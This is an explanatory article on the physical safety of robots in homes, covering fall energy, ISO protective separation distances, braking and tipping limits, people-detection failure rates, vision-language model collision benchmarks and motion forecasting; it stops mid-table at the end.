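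In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that full-size walking robots are not currently safe to be near. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest, but his argument rests on physics. People walk with springy legs that store energy in the tendons and reuse it at the next step. Most humanoids are stiff, and when they start to tip, powerful motors add energy to the legs to get the feet back under the body. If this works, the legs push the extra energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds, but if it fails, the robot falls with its legs swinging fast and can hit whatever is in the way.

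A reader suggested to Brooks that the robot could cut its motors once it senses it is falling. Brooks replied that the limbs would keep their kinetic energy, like a falling axe. Cutting the motors at that point is too late, so the robot has to avoid falling.

Brooks also warns against judging big robots by small ones. If a robot doubles in size in every direction, its mass grows eightfold, and he reckons the energy needed to keep it balanced does too. A fall releases sixteen times the energy, because the heavier robot also drops twice as far. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size robot while it walks, which few rooms in a home would allow.

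The cube rule holds only for robots of the same design, and NEO is built differently from Unitree's G1. Scaled up to NEO's height, the 127 cm, 35 kg G1 would weigh about 80 kg, while NEO weighs 30 kg. Lighter construction can therefore keep a robot's weight far below what the rule predicts, which supports Børnich. But even a light robot falls hard. If NEO toppled like a uniform pole, it would release about 250 joules, nearly eight times the energy of its hand at top speed, and its head would reach the floor at 7 metres per second. A 90 kg robot of the same height would release about 740 joules.

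Padding only partly softens a fall. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes tests in which a humanoid called PM01 slipped, tripped or lost power. Soft protectors lowered the median pressure where it hit the ground from 19.5 to 11.3 megapascals. That is still 1,130 newtons per square centimetre, ten times the highest average pressure at which pain began in the 40 men. A person's body would give way more than the ground and spread the load, but the tests mainly show how to protect the robot.

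Better perception of people does little to keep a robot from falling. A robot can locate a toddler exactly and still slip on a wet floor, trip over a toy or lose power. Detecting the toy would help, but that requires perceiving the floor rather than people. Locating the toddler does let the robot stay further away than its own height, or stand still until the child has gone, unless the child is holding the robot's hand.

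Better balance control would help more. A controller that detects a slip sooner can correct it with a smaller, gentler step, and one that detects an unavoidable fall early enough could make the robot crouch or turn away from the person. If the robot slowly lowered its centre of mass to half its usual height before toppling, the fall would release half as much energy. Balance control is also software, and often learned, so Børnich's division between AI and hardware doesn't hold for falls. AI can reduce the danger, but mostly by keeping the robot upright rather than by predicting where people will go.

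If a robot loses power, its controller can't help unless the joints have brakes or dampers that work without power. Brooks considers wheeled robots inherently safer because they don't fall over when they lose power. A wheeled robot with a wide base and a low centre of gravity can stop suddenly beside a child and stay upright. The robots that folded laundry in strangers' homes and served breakfast in Wuhan both had wheels. Their main limitation is that they can't climb stairs.

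## How far away must a person be for a fast robot to stop in time?

Even a wheeled robot, which can stop suddenly without falling over, needs room to stop. It takes time to detect a person and more time to brake, and both the robot and the person keep moving during that time. The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before contact. Factories use it in speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track people's distance from the robot, and the robot slows or stops before the gap gets too small. Calculating this distance also shows how much a home robot would gain from quicker perception, better prediction or stronger brakes.

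### Deriving the distance

Suppose a person and a robot are heading straight towards each other. During its reaction time the robot carries on at its original speed. Then it brakes, which takes:

braking time = robot's speed ÷ deceleration

Its average speed while braking is half its original speed, so it covers:

braking distance = robot's speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The person keeps walking all this time and covers:

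person's travel = approach speed × (reaction time + braking time)

The formula adds these distances to three allowances:

separation distance = person's travel + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + intrusion allowance + error in the person's position + error in the robot's position

The intrusion allowance accounts for body parts that get past the sensor before it detects them. A sensor that reliably detects a torso may miss an outstretched hand, which can be half a metre closer to the robot.

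The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification that also set the pain limits. Hartmann and colleagues report that it became a binding requirement in ISO 10218-2:2025, where clause 5.14.5 covers the method and Annex L contains the formula. Like the first part of the standard, this part excludes household products. It also excludes places open to the public or to anyone but working adults, and the mobility of robots on moving platforms (ISO, 2025). The maker of a home robot can use the formula but can't claim to comply with the standard.

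Another standard, ISO 13855, sets the person's speed at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for reaching hands and arms, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. If the higher speed gives a distance of more than half a metre, designers may recalculate with 1.6, but the result must still be at least half a metre. The 2024 edition, which the Slovenian standards body SIST (2025) has adopted, added a calculation for mobile machines when a person's direction of approach is unknown. It also includes the extra distance a machine covers if it is still speeding up during its reaction time.

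Neither speed is meant to represent a child at play. CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010* notes that the older edition, to which ISO 10218-2 still refers, does not cover running, jumping or falling.

### The distances in a home

Take a robot that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, and let the three allowances add up to 0.2 metres. A person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and reacts in 0.1 seconds, it brakes for 0.4 seconds, and the gap has to be:

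1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 2 × 0.1 + 2² ÷ (2 × 5) + 0.2 = 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.6 metres

| Part of the gap (metres) | Robot at 0.25 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s | Robot at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s | Robot at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.240 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Braking distance | 0.006 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Allowances | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
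| Total | 0.47 | 1.60 | 2.68 |

The distance the person walks makes up about half of the total in every column, so even a robot moving at only 0.25 metres per second needs almost half a metre.

Hallways in homes are often about a metre wide, and the aisle between two facing kitchen counters is usually not much wider. A long hallway has room for a gap of 1.6 or even 2.7 metres between a robot and someone coming the other way. But when they pass each other, the person comes much closer than 0.47 metres, so the robot has to stand still or be harmless to touch. In a kitchen three metres square, a robot in the middle that needs 1.6 metres can work at full speed only while everyone else stays in the corners. If it needs 2.7 metres, it can't work at full speed while anyone else is in the room.

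If a child is running at 3 metres per second, the gap the fast robot needs to stop in time grows from 1.6 to 2.3 metres with the short reaction time, and from 2.7 to 3.8 metres with the long one.

### Which improvement helps most?

Intelligence can shorten the reaction time, reduce the position errors and justify an approach speed below 1.6 metres per second. Stronger brakes shorten both the braking distance and the distance the person walks, because the robot stops sooner. Some hardware also shortens the reaction time, such as a faster computer chip or a camera that takes more pictures per second.

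To find which factor most limits a robot's safe speed, we can set the distance to the person at one metre, roughly the space in a kitchen aisle, and solve the formula for speed. The table does this for a robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds and one that takes 0.4 seconds, then recalculates the safe speed with one improvement at a time.

| Change | Safe speed if the robot reacts in 0.1 s | Safe speed if it reacts in 0.4 s |
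|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Halve the reaction time | 1.41 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| Halve the allowances | 1.34 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| Halve the assumed approach speed | 1.68 m/s | 0.76 m/s |
| Double the deceleration | 1.82 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Know that the person will not approach | 2.37 m/s | 1.46 m/s |

Halving the reaction time lets the slow-reacting robot move more than three times as fast and still stop in time, while better brakes barely help it. For the quick one, doubling the deceleration adds almost three times as much speed as halving the reaction time. At this distance, the two improvements add the same speed when the reaction time is about 0.2 seconds. Whether perception or braking limits a robot's speed therefore depends heavily on how quickly its controller responds in practice.

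Being certain that the person will stay put shortens the required gap more than anything else in both columns. In the earlier example, it removes the person's travel and cuts the gap from 1.6 metres to 0.8. Such certainty is hard to get, so this is weaker support than it looks for the claim that robots mainly lack intelligence. Suppose the robot relies on the shorter gap, but the person starts walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second when they are 0.8 metres apart. The robot reacts after 0.1 seconds and brakes as hard as it can, but it is still moving at about 1.3 metres per second when it hits them.

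The robot only has to predict a person's movement over the next half second, which is how long it takes to react and stop. That is much easier than predicting where they will be in five seconds, partly because a person who is standing still cannot instantly walk at 1.6 metres per second. If they accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, they cover 0.25 metres in that half second instead of 0.8, and the required distance falls to 1.05 metres. The robot can get more than two-thirds of the possible reduction by accurately measuring how the person is moving now, without knowing what they intend to do. It would still have to allow for an arm, which can reach out quickly while the feet stay still.

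Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) take this approach with an industrial arm in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. They blame unnecessary stops on cautious assumptions, such as a constant walking speed. Their method instead uses the person's measured acceleration to calculate how close the person and the arm would get if the arm braked now. It then adjusts the arm's speed and path, and is designed to stay within the industrial rules.

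### How hard can a robot brake?

Doubling the deceleration to 10 metres per second squared may be realistic for a light arm on a heavy base. For a whole robot on wheels, even 5 is optimistic, because braking tips a tall machine forwards. The wheels start to lift when the deceleration reaches:

gravity × distance from the centre of gravity to the front wheels ÷ height of the centre of gravity

If the centre of gravity is 0.6 metres above the floor and the front wheels are 0.25 metres ahead of it, the robot can brake at up to 9.8 × 0.25 ÷ 0.6, or about 4.1 metres per second squared, before it tips forward. A robot carrying a full laundry basket at chest height would tip under gentler braking. Weak brakes can increase the gap a robot needs as much as slow reactions can. If the robot in the first example could brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it would need 2.64 metres instead of 1.6,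 almost exactly what it would need if its reaction time quadrupled.

Walking robots need more distance. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) timed how long Siemens's installation of a Unitree G1 takes to stop. The robot carried small cubes around a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anyone stepping through, covered the open side. Detecting an interruption, processing it and sending the stop command by radio normally took about 0.1 seconds. The robot then took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to reach a balanced standstill. The engineers put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, in which a person walks 1.76 metres. Instant detection would shorten that distance by less than 0.2 metres.

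Most of the delay comes from balance. A robot with one foot in the air usually can't freeze, because it could fall. It first has to put the foot down somewhere that will support it. In twelve trials, the engineers deliberately cut the robot's connection, and each time it came to a stand without falling, after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Better balance software might shorten this delay, so the obstacle is partly intelligence, but perceiving people perfectly wouldn't remove it.

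A softer body can also shorten the distance a robot needs. If contact at low speed is harmless, the robot only has to slow to that speed before it reaches the person.

### What factories have measured

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues adjusted these distances in two working production cells (*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, 2026). A laser scanner watches the floor around each robot. When someone enters an outer warning zone, the robot slows in proportion to how close they are, and it stops when they reach the inner protective zone. A bigger protective zone lets the robot move faster, but people walking past then trigger more stops. The right size depends on foot traffic, which nobody knows when the cell is set up.

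The researchers, from the Fraunhofer institute for manufacturing engineering in Stuttgart, installed a camera to record where people stood over several shifts. They then replayed the movements against different zone sizes and counted the stops each size would have caused. In one cell, the protective distance could fall from 1.744 to 1.435 metres and still satisfy the formula. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells.

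That is a real but modest gain, and even the reduced distance is greater than the width of most hallways. The method also depends on people continuing to behave much as they did during the recording, which is reasonable for a workstation but less so for a family whose baby has just learned to crawl. The camera only produced a suggestion for a safety engineer to review, so its mistakes could not make the robot less safe. A home robot that relied on its cameras to decide when to stop would not have that protection.

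Zones that change as the robot works can save more time. Bajrami and colleagues cite work by Scalera and colleagues, who continuously recalculated the zone around an arm and cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone. Their tests assumed that the robot always knew exactly where the person was. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a similar system that surrounds each segment of a robot arm with an invisible sphere. Every tenth of a second, the system recalculates the spheres, which grow as the arm speeds up and shrink as it slows. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety stops. That delay would hardly matter for housework, though it would probably be longer in a home where a toddler follows the robot around.

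These distances are harder to keep at very close range. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026) had volunteers place small blocks on a grid 24 centimetres across while a robot arm tried to hold its position at the centre. The software simulates a compressed spring that pushes the arm away from a nearby hand. They calculated a separation distance of 0.35 metres for an arm speed of 0.3 metres per second. In trials lasting more than a minute, hands were closer than that for an average of 4.6 seconds. With the strongest springs, this fell to 0.5 seconds.

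Their 0.35 metres also rests on optimistic assumptions. They assume that a hand approaches at no more than 0.8 metres per second, which they justify by the small workspace. At 1.6 metres per second, the required distance would be 0.53 metres. They also assume a reaction time of 0.08 seconds, although their camera software updated the hand's position only ten times a second. A hand that starts moving just after an update can go undetected for another tenth of a second, and adding this delay raises the distance from 0.35 to 0.46 metres. The arm was slow and backed away, so nobody in these trials was in much danger, but the experiment shows that someone working right where the robot is will sometimes come closer than the required distance, even when the robot moves away.

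### The person behind the wall

These calculations all assume that the robot can see the person in time. In a home, walls often prevent this. For example, a robot might be driving along a hallway when someone walks out of an open doorway on one side and turns towards it from half a metre away.

Now give the robot perfect software. It detects the person with no delay at all and knows everyone's position exactly, so it needs no allowances. It still has to brake while the person keeps walking, which means that the sight distance, the gap at the moment the person becomes visible, must be at least:

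approach speed × robot's speed ÷ deceleration + robot's speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Solving this for the robot's speed gives the limit that the sight line sets:

top speed = √(approach speed² + 2 × deceleration × sight distance) − approach speed

√(1.6² + 2 × 5 × 0.5) − 1.6 = √7.56 − 1.6 ≈ 1.15 metres per second

No software can guarantee that a robot with these brakes will stop in time if it drives any faster. Real robots are well below this limit.

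| Sight distance | Perfect software | Reacts in 0.1 s, 0.2 m allowances | Reacts in 0.4 s, 0.2 m allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 3.15 m/s | 2.46 m/s | 1.36 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.94 m/s | 1.19 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.15 m/s | 0.31 m/s | No safe speed |

The slow-reacting robot has no safe speed at half a metre because the person covers 0.64 metres before the robot begins to brake. Software still matters a great deal at a doorway, since perfecting it would nearly quadruple the safe speed of the robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds, to 1.15 metres per second. Going faster safely would require stronger brakes or seeing the person from farther away. The formula multiplies braking strength by viewing distance, so doubling either one raises the limit to 1.94 metres per second.

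Giving the robot a longer view is often easier than shortening its stopping distance. Its planner can move it to the far side of the hallway before it reaches the doorway, so that it sees more of the room. Its owner could also put a sensor in the room or shut the door. Memory and hearing are of limited help. A robot that hears footsteps or remembers that a child went into the room has a reason to slow down. But to go faster than its sight line allows, it would have to be sure that nobody is in there, and silence is poor evidence of that.

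The distance shrinks further as the robot reaches the doorway. A robot half a metre wide in the middle of a one-metre hallway has 0.25 metres between its side and the door frame. At that distance, the formula gives a maximum speed of 0.65 metres per second, even with perfect software. This limit is stricter than necessary because the robot is by then moving past the person rather than towards them, though they could still walk into its side.

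Slowing from 2 metres per second to 0.31 for the last metre before a doorway adds less than three seconds. But the robot that takes 0.4 seconds to react can't pass an open doorway safely at any speed unless its body is safe to bump into.

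## How reliably can a robot see the people in a home?

Stopping distances only protect people the robot has noticed. The robot needs to know whether anyone is there, where each part of their body is and how fast each part is moving. Missing a person is by far the worst error, because if the robot places someone 20 cm too far away, keeping an extra 20 cm of distance makes up for it.

Speed is hard to measure because most sensors only measure position, so the robot has to compare positions over time. If two measurements 0.04 seconds apart are each wrong by 2 cm in opposite directions, the calculated speed is off by 1 metre per second. Comparing positions 0.4 seconds apart cuts the error to 0.1 metres per second, but the result is then slightly out of date. In simulated tests of a depth camera on a robot, *FRESHR-GSI* (2025) found average errors of 11.3% in a person's distance and 16.6% in their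 speed. At 2 metres, an 11.3% error is 23 cm, more than the 20 cm that the earlier examples allowed for all position errors and outstretched hands combined. The software also sometimes registered movement when the person was standing still.

### What each sensor can do

| Sensor | Range | Speed | Main blind spots | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Across a room | 15 to 60 pictures a second | Darkness; doesn't measure distance directly | Low, but needs a powerful computer |
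| Depth camera | A few metres | 15 to 30 pictures a second | Glass, mirrors, shiny floors | Low to moderate |
| 3D lidar | Up to 250 metres | 10 to 20 scans a second | Glass; gaps between beams | High |
| Radar | Across a room | 10 to 20 scans a second | Fine detail, such as hands | Low |
| Capacitive skin | About 30 cm | Responds in 0.015 seconds | Everything further away | Low per sensor, but has to cover the body |
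| Touch skin | None | Responds on contact | Everything until contact | Also has to cover the body |

A stereo depth camera compares two pictures taken from slightly different positions, while a time-of-flight camera measures how long its own light takes to return. Radar uses radio waves, which work in the dark and pass through blankets. It can directly measure how fast something is approaching, but its image is too coarse to locate a hand precisely.

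Even a good lidar leaves gaps between its beams. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk, 2026) used one with 128 rows of beams, 0.7 degrees apart. At 5 metres the rows are 6 cm apart, so a toddler's forearm could lie between two of them. *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that 3D lidars are too expensive, heavy and power-hungry for compact indoor robots, which usually combine a camera with a flat lidar that scans a single horizontal slice of the room. The robot in *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) needed a camera to tell which shape in that slice was the person, and one leg sometimes hid the other.

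Watching for people also uses a lot of electricity. *The Cost of Watching Humans* (leeander, 2026) roughly estimates that sensors and their computer draw 50 to 160 watts, while a humanoid standing at a dishwasher uses about 350 in total. The article promotes a startup's capacitive skin, which detects a nearby body by the way it disturbs a weak electric field. The skin needs very little power but gives little warning. If a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared, detecting them 30 cm away leaves enough room to stop the arm only if it is moving at up to about 0.7 metres per second. The skin would still be a useful backup for cameras that miss someone close by.

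In 2025 the Belgian research centre imec called for proximity sensors that update at least 90 times a second, or every 0.011 seconds. The software that interprets the data is often slower. *Fast and Accurate Body Estimation in Pixels, World Space and Scenes* (Cao, 2026) presents a body tracker called FAB that, on a desktop graphics card, takes 0.026 seconds to process a picture of one person and 0.065 seconds for four. The system in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) takes 0.066 seconds and spends over two-thirds of that time checking for unfamiliar inputs. A total reaction time of 0.1 seconds is therefore possible, but with little time to spare.

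### The hard cases in a home

Furniture and the robot's own arm can hide people from its camera. An arm 10 cm wide and 30 cm from the camera blocks a strip 67 cm wide 2 metres away, enough to hide a child. A second camera elsewhere on the body would solve much of this problem.

Partly hidden people are also harder to recognize. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested pedestrian detectors for cars and found that hiding any joint raised the miss rate. Hiding the lower body raised it most, and a table or kitchen counter often hides the lower body. The body tracker in *Human3R* (2025) sometimes misses people whose heads are out of view, and a robot bending over a dishwasher often wouldn't see the head of an adult next to it.

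Detectors are particularly weak at finding people on the floor. Kramer and colleagues recorded people walking, standing, sitting and lying, 5 to 30 metres from a lidar, a colour camera and a thermal camera. They scored detectors by average precision, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and counts a detection only if the predicted box overlaps the real one by at least half. Their own detector scored 68.0 for walking people and 18.4 for lying people. The best of the ten methods scored 23.8 for lying people. Low scores can come from misplaced boxes as well as missed people, because a small error in height greatly reduces the overlap of a flat box, so 23.8 is not the percentage of lying people found. But when Kramer and colleagues removed lying people from the training data, the score for them fell to nearly zero with every detector they tested. A network trained mostly on upright adults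 may therefore fail to recognize a baby on a rug.

A blanket hides almost all of a person's outline. *DiSRT-In-Bed* (2025) reports that research on people in bed has too little data and relies on depth images, which show the shape of the bedding.

Glass and mirrors cause errors in the sensors that measure distance. Lidar's laser beams can pass through a glass door, and according to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026), lidar detects glass reliably only from close by and nearly head-on. In *GlassGuard*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) combined lidar with cameras and recovered 85% of the glass. Mirrors can be worse, because the robot may see a child's reflection and place the child behind the wall. The resulting depth images can look plausible and still be wrong, according to *When Depth Lies* (2026). One remedy is to slow down when the data look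 unreliable. The robot in *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) slows to 0.15 metres per second when it rates more than 40% of its view as unreliable, though large mirrors and wet floors can still make it miss obstacles.

Darkness is easier to deal with. Lidar, radar and thermal cameras work in unlit rooms, and training can improve detection with ordinary cameras. A standard detector found 91.2% of people in artificially darkened pictures. After Cao retrained it on examples that included dark, blurred and rotated pictures, it found 97.9%. The retrained detector also reported people in 10.9% of pictures that contained nobody, up from 3.6%. That is probably a good trade if a false detection only makes the robot slow down.

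Pets need separate treatment, because software that fits a human skeleton to a picture doesn't work on a cat. The robot could use a second detector for animals or slow down for anything that moves, though slowing down for movement wouldn't protect a sleeping dog. Capacitive skin should respond to pets too, since it detects the water in a body.

While driving, a robot can avoid many of these problems by treating everything solid as an obstacle. It doesn't have to recognize a baby to steer around one. This doesn't work when the robot's job is to touch things, because a toddler under a blanket looks much like the bedding the robot is supposed to pick up.

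### How often they miss, and for how long

| Situation | Share of people missed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden people | 0.4% and 6.9%, in two sets of pictures | Cao |
| Artificially dark pictures, harder set | About 9% | Cao |
| Crowds | 25% | Cao |
| Indoors in good light | 9% | A smart cane for blind people |
| Streets filmed from above | 57% and 74%, in two places | Taiwo and Ekechi |

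*An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (2026) tested a cheap smart cane on only about 120 encounters with people. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) reports the worst figures, but its videos were filmed from high up, where pedestrians look small, so a home robot should do much better. Its findings on the causes of danger are more useful. The researchers placed imaginary robots in the videos and checked when each should have stopped. Failing to detect people caused more missed dangers than errors in estimating their positions did.

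When trackers do find someone, they usually place the joints within several centimetres. FAB's average joint error was 5.3 cm in everyday scenes, where Cao supplied the location of each person. In difficult occlusion cases, where FAB had to find the people itself, it was 10.8 cm. *MoPO* (2026), a method designed for hidden bodies, reports 7.6 cm when people block each other from view. These figures leave out error in the person's overall position, which matters to a robot. Researchers conventionally line up the estimated pelvis with the real one before comparing the other joints, so a tracker can score well while placing the whole person too far away.

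Some errors are also much larger than the average. Among 768 people who overlapped heavily with someone else in the picture, FAB's average error was 7.0 cm, but the error exceeded 15 cm for 7.4% of them. When most of a person is out of sight, the estimate can fail completely. *SAM-Body4D* (2025) shows an earlier tracker producing distorted, unstable bodies in such cases.

A miss lasting a single picture is almost harmless, because the next one arrives within a few hundredths of a second. Injuries come from misses that last until the robot can no longer stop. The chance of missing a person in a given picture and all of the next n − 1 is:

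chance of n misses in a row = m × r^(n − 1)

Here m is the average miss rate, and r is the chance of a miss right after another miss. Suppose a detector misses people in 1% of pictures and takes 25 pictures a second. Ten misses in a row last 0.4 seconds, in which a person walks 64 cm. If the misses were independent, r would also be 1%, and the chance would be 0.01^10, or one in 100 billion billion. But whatever caused the first miss, such as a table or a dark corner, is usually still there in the next picture. If r is 90%, the chance is:

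0.01 × 0.9^9 ≈ 0.0039, or about 1 in 260

A robot that meets people forty times a day would then have such a miss at the critical moment about once a week. Both detectors have an average miss rate of 1%, so that figure alone is almost useless for judging safety.

The same problem affects testing, because consecutive pictures in a video are not independent trials. An hour of video at 25 pictures a second contains 90,000 pictures. If a detector missed nobody and the pictures were independent, testers could be 95% confident that its miss rate was below about 0.003%. If each ten-second block counts as one trial, there are only 360 trials, and testers can be 95% confident only that the detector fails in fewer than about 0.8% of blocks. Taiwo and Ekechi calculated their uncertainty from ten-second blocks for this reason. Thumm and colleagues also reduced their sample, because consecutive inputs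 to their system shared 49 of 50 body poses.

At close range, people often block a robot's view of one another. Wenninger and Skantze (2026), in *Face versus Body Tracking for Human–Robot Interaction*, filmed people from a stationary conversational robot in an office. People often disappeared behind others for more than 30 frames, or over a second, and some turned around while hidden and reappeared on the unexpected side. The tracker confused people's identities 78 times. Giving it a longer memory and having it recognize people by their clothing and appearance cut this to 40. A robot hardly needs to know who someone is in order to stop, but a mix-up can combine two people's positions and produce a false speed.

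### Can a vision-language model see a collision coming?

A vision-language model (VLM) answers questions about pictures. It could be a useful safety monitor because it can recognize unusual dangers, such as a pan of hot oil. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests whether VLMs can also tell when a robot is touching something or is about to. Its benchmark, TouchSafeBench, contains 2,940 simulated episodes in 49 indoor scenes, in which a robot shares a space with a person and either follows them or moves objects. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers don't depend on human judgement.

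Each question shows three moments from an episode. In one task, the model classifies the robot as safe, touching an object or wall, or touching the person. In the other, it predicts whether the robot will hit an object or wall within about a second, hit the person within about two-thirds of a second, or do neither. Each task has 450 clips divided equally among the three answers, so guessing would get a third right. Some of the safe clips are near misses, where the person is within 1.5 metres but no collision follows.

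The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the last of which Google trained for robotics. A human expert answered some of the same questions. The main score, macro-F1, combines what share of real cases the model catches with how often its reports are correct. It is averaged over the three answers, and a perfect score is 100. In the table, "two cameras" means one on the robot's arm and one on the person's head, and "four cameras" adds two outside views.

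| | Contact now, two cameras | Contact now, four cameras | Warning, two cameras | Warning, four cameras | False alarms on near misses, two cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9 | 56.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8 | 51.2 | 48.0 | 48.9 | 64% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 34% |
| Human expert | 58.3 | 74.1 | 59.9 | 75.3 | 47% |

Adding depth images barely helped. The best warning score, 51.2, came from Gemini 3.1 Pro with colour-coded depth. A top-down map of both paths reduced false alarms to between 6% and 34%, but made the models much worse at recognizing contact that was already happening.

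On average, the models recognized 39% of collisions with people and 21% of those with objects. They did better at warning of collisions in advance, catching 57% of those with people and 34% of those with objects. In some failures, a wall filled the arm camera's view, and the model treated the rest of the robot as safe because it was further back. In others, it didn't report contact because no dent or overlapping surfaces were visible. The models also raised alarms because a person looked close, even when the robot wasn't heading towards them.

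The expert's modest score with two cameras suggests that three pictures often don't contain the answer. But GPT-5.5 also did badly on real recordings of a wheeled robot among walking people. It was the only model the researchers tried on them. When asked whether the robot was within 1 metre of the person wearing the camera, it was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Its answers nearly always matched its own distance estimates, but these were poor. In 6 of the 20 pictures where the true distance was over 2 metres, it estimated less than 1 metre. It did better at predicting an approach, with 66% correct.

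All three models now have successors, but there appear to be no published TouchSafeBench results for newer models as of early December 2026, so the scores may understate what current models can do. *EgoSafetyBench* (2026), a separate benchmark from June, found that VLMs overlooked specific hazards and that misleading visual cues could fool them.

These results are a good reason not to make a VLM the only safety monitor, but they don't rule out other ways of detecting collisions. A robot's joint sensors give the position of its arm, so ordinary software can calculate the distance between the arm and nearby lidar points. Wang and colleagues gave the models no joint data and left a comparison with geometric methods to future work.

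### What a certified sensor adds

A sensor that stops a robot before it hits someone performs a safety function, so its maker has to show that it rarely fails. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a to e. Robots that work beside people commonly need level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

For certification, the standard requires a suitable design as well as a low failure rate, along with checks that detect faults and protection against software errors and against single causes that disable several parts at once. A safety laser scanner can meet these requirements because it only has to measure whether anything is inside a set zone. If its window gets dirty or a component breaks, it detects the fault and stops the machine. A camera with a neural network can mistake a child for a cushion even when every component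 is working, and hardware checks won't detect the mistake.

Thumm and colleagues came close to the required failure rate with cameras and neural networks. Their system draws a region around each of the person's joints that should contain the joint's true position, and stops the robot if it could enter that region. They took the cases where a joint fell outside its region and replayed them in 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot. Only four led to a dangerous failure. From this, the researchers calculated with 99.999% confidence that the system would have at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours.

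That result depends on favourable conditions. The test motions came from one person in a laboratory, the system relies on only one person being present, and the researchers removed any movement faster than 2 metres per second. They also assumed that a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. In a busy kitchen that could easily be 23 minutes, which would raise the limit roughly tenfold and put it well above what level d allows. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that their system couldn't qualify for a fault-tolerant design on its own, because it has no backup hardware.

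Constantin Scholz, who leads an imec venture developing such sensors, favours combining several types of sensor with fixed algorithms. Imec considers this more reliable than software that only learns from labelled pictures. Fixed algorithms are easier to check, but they still need a rule for telling people from objects.

Certified 3D sensors already exist. The German manufacturer SICK sells a time-of-flight camera, the safeVisionary2, certified to level c, one step below d. Like a laser scanner, it monitors set zones and doesn't track a person's limbs. According to Thumm and colleagues, zone-based systems treat every object in the zone as a person and assume the person's arms could be stretched out in any direction. This works for a robot crossing a room, if it has enough space, but not for one making a bed, because it has to reach into the zone and touch what is there.

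## Can a robot predict where people will move and plan around them?

After a robot locates a person, it has to work out where that person could be by the time it stops. It can assume they will keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction, predict their movement with a neural network trained on recordings of people, or allow for every place they could physically reach. Predicting a smaller area lets the robot keep working closer to people, but makes it more likely that the person will end up outside that area.

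### How accurate are forecasts?

The straight-line method, known as constant velocity, takes one line of arithmetic:

future position = current position + velocity × time

Adding the person's acceleration sounds like an improvement, but it tends to make longer forecasts worse. *SANDO* (2026), which describes a planner for robots among moving obstacles, explains that a velocity error grows in proportion to time, while an acceleration error grows with its square:

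position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

If a person's measured velocity is off by 0.2 metres per second, the predicted position is off by 10 cm after half a second and 40 cm after two seconds. If the measured acceleration is off by 1 metre per second squared, the predicted position is off by 12.5 cm after half a second and 2 metres after two seconds. Large acceleration errors are common because the robot has to calculate velocity from changes in position, and then acceleration from changes in that velocity.

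Learned predictors can use clues that straight-line prediction leaves out, such as a change of posture before a turn. They take in up to about three seconds of movement and predict the next few seconds. *Long-Term Prediction of Local and Global Human Motion with Occlusion Recovery* (Yang, Heutger and colleagues, 2026) forecasts every joint of the body, including the person's movement through the room. *UPTor* (Nilavadi, Rudenko and Linder, 2025) also forecasts the whole body, and reports the error in the person's path separately. *Human Motion Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Falqueto, Basei and colleagues, 2026) studies people doing assembly work. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (Al-Tawil, Jung and Al-Hamadi, 2026) reports tests on pedestrians filmed from above.

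| Forecast | Time ahead | Average error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body, two sets of recordings | 0.4 s | 8.5 and 10.5 cm | Yang and colleagues |
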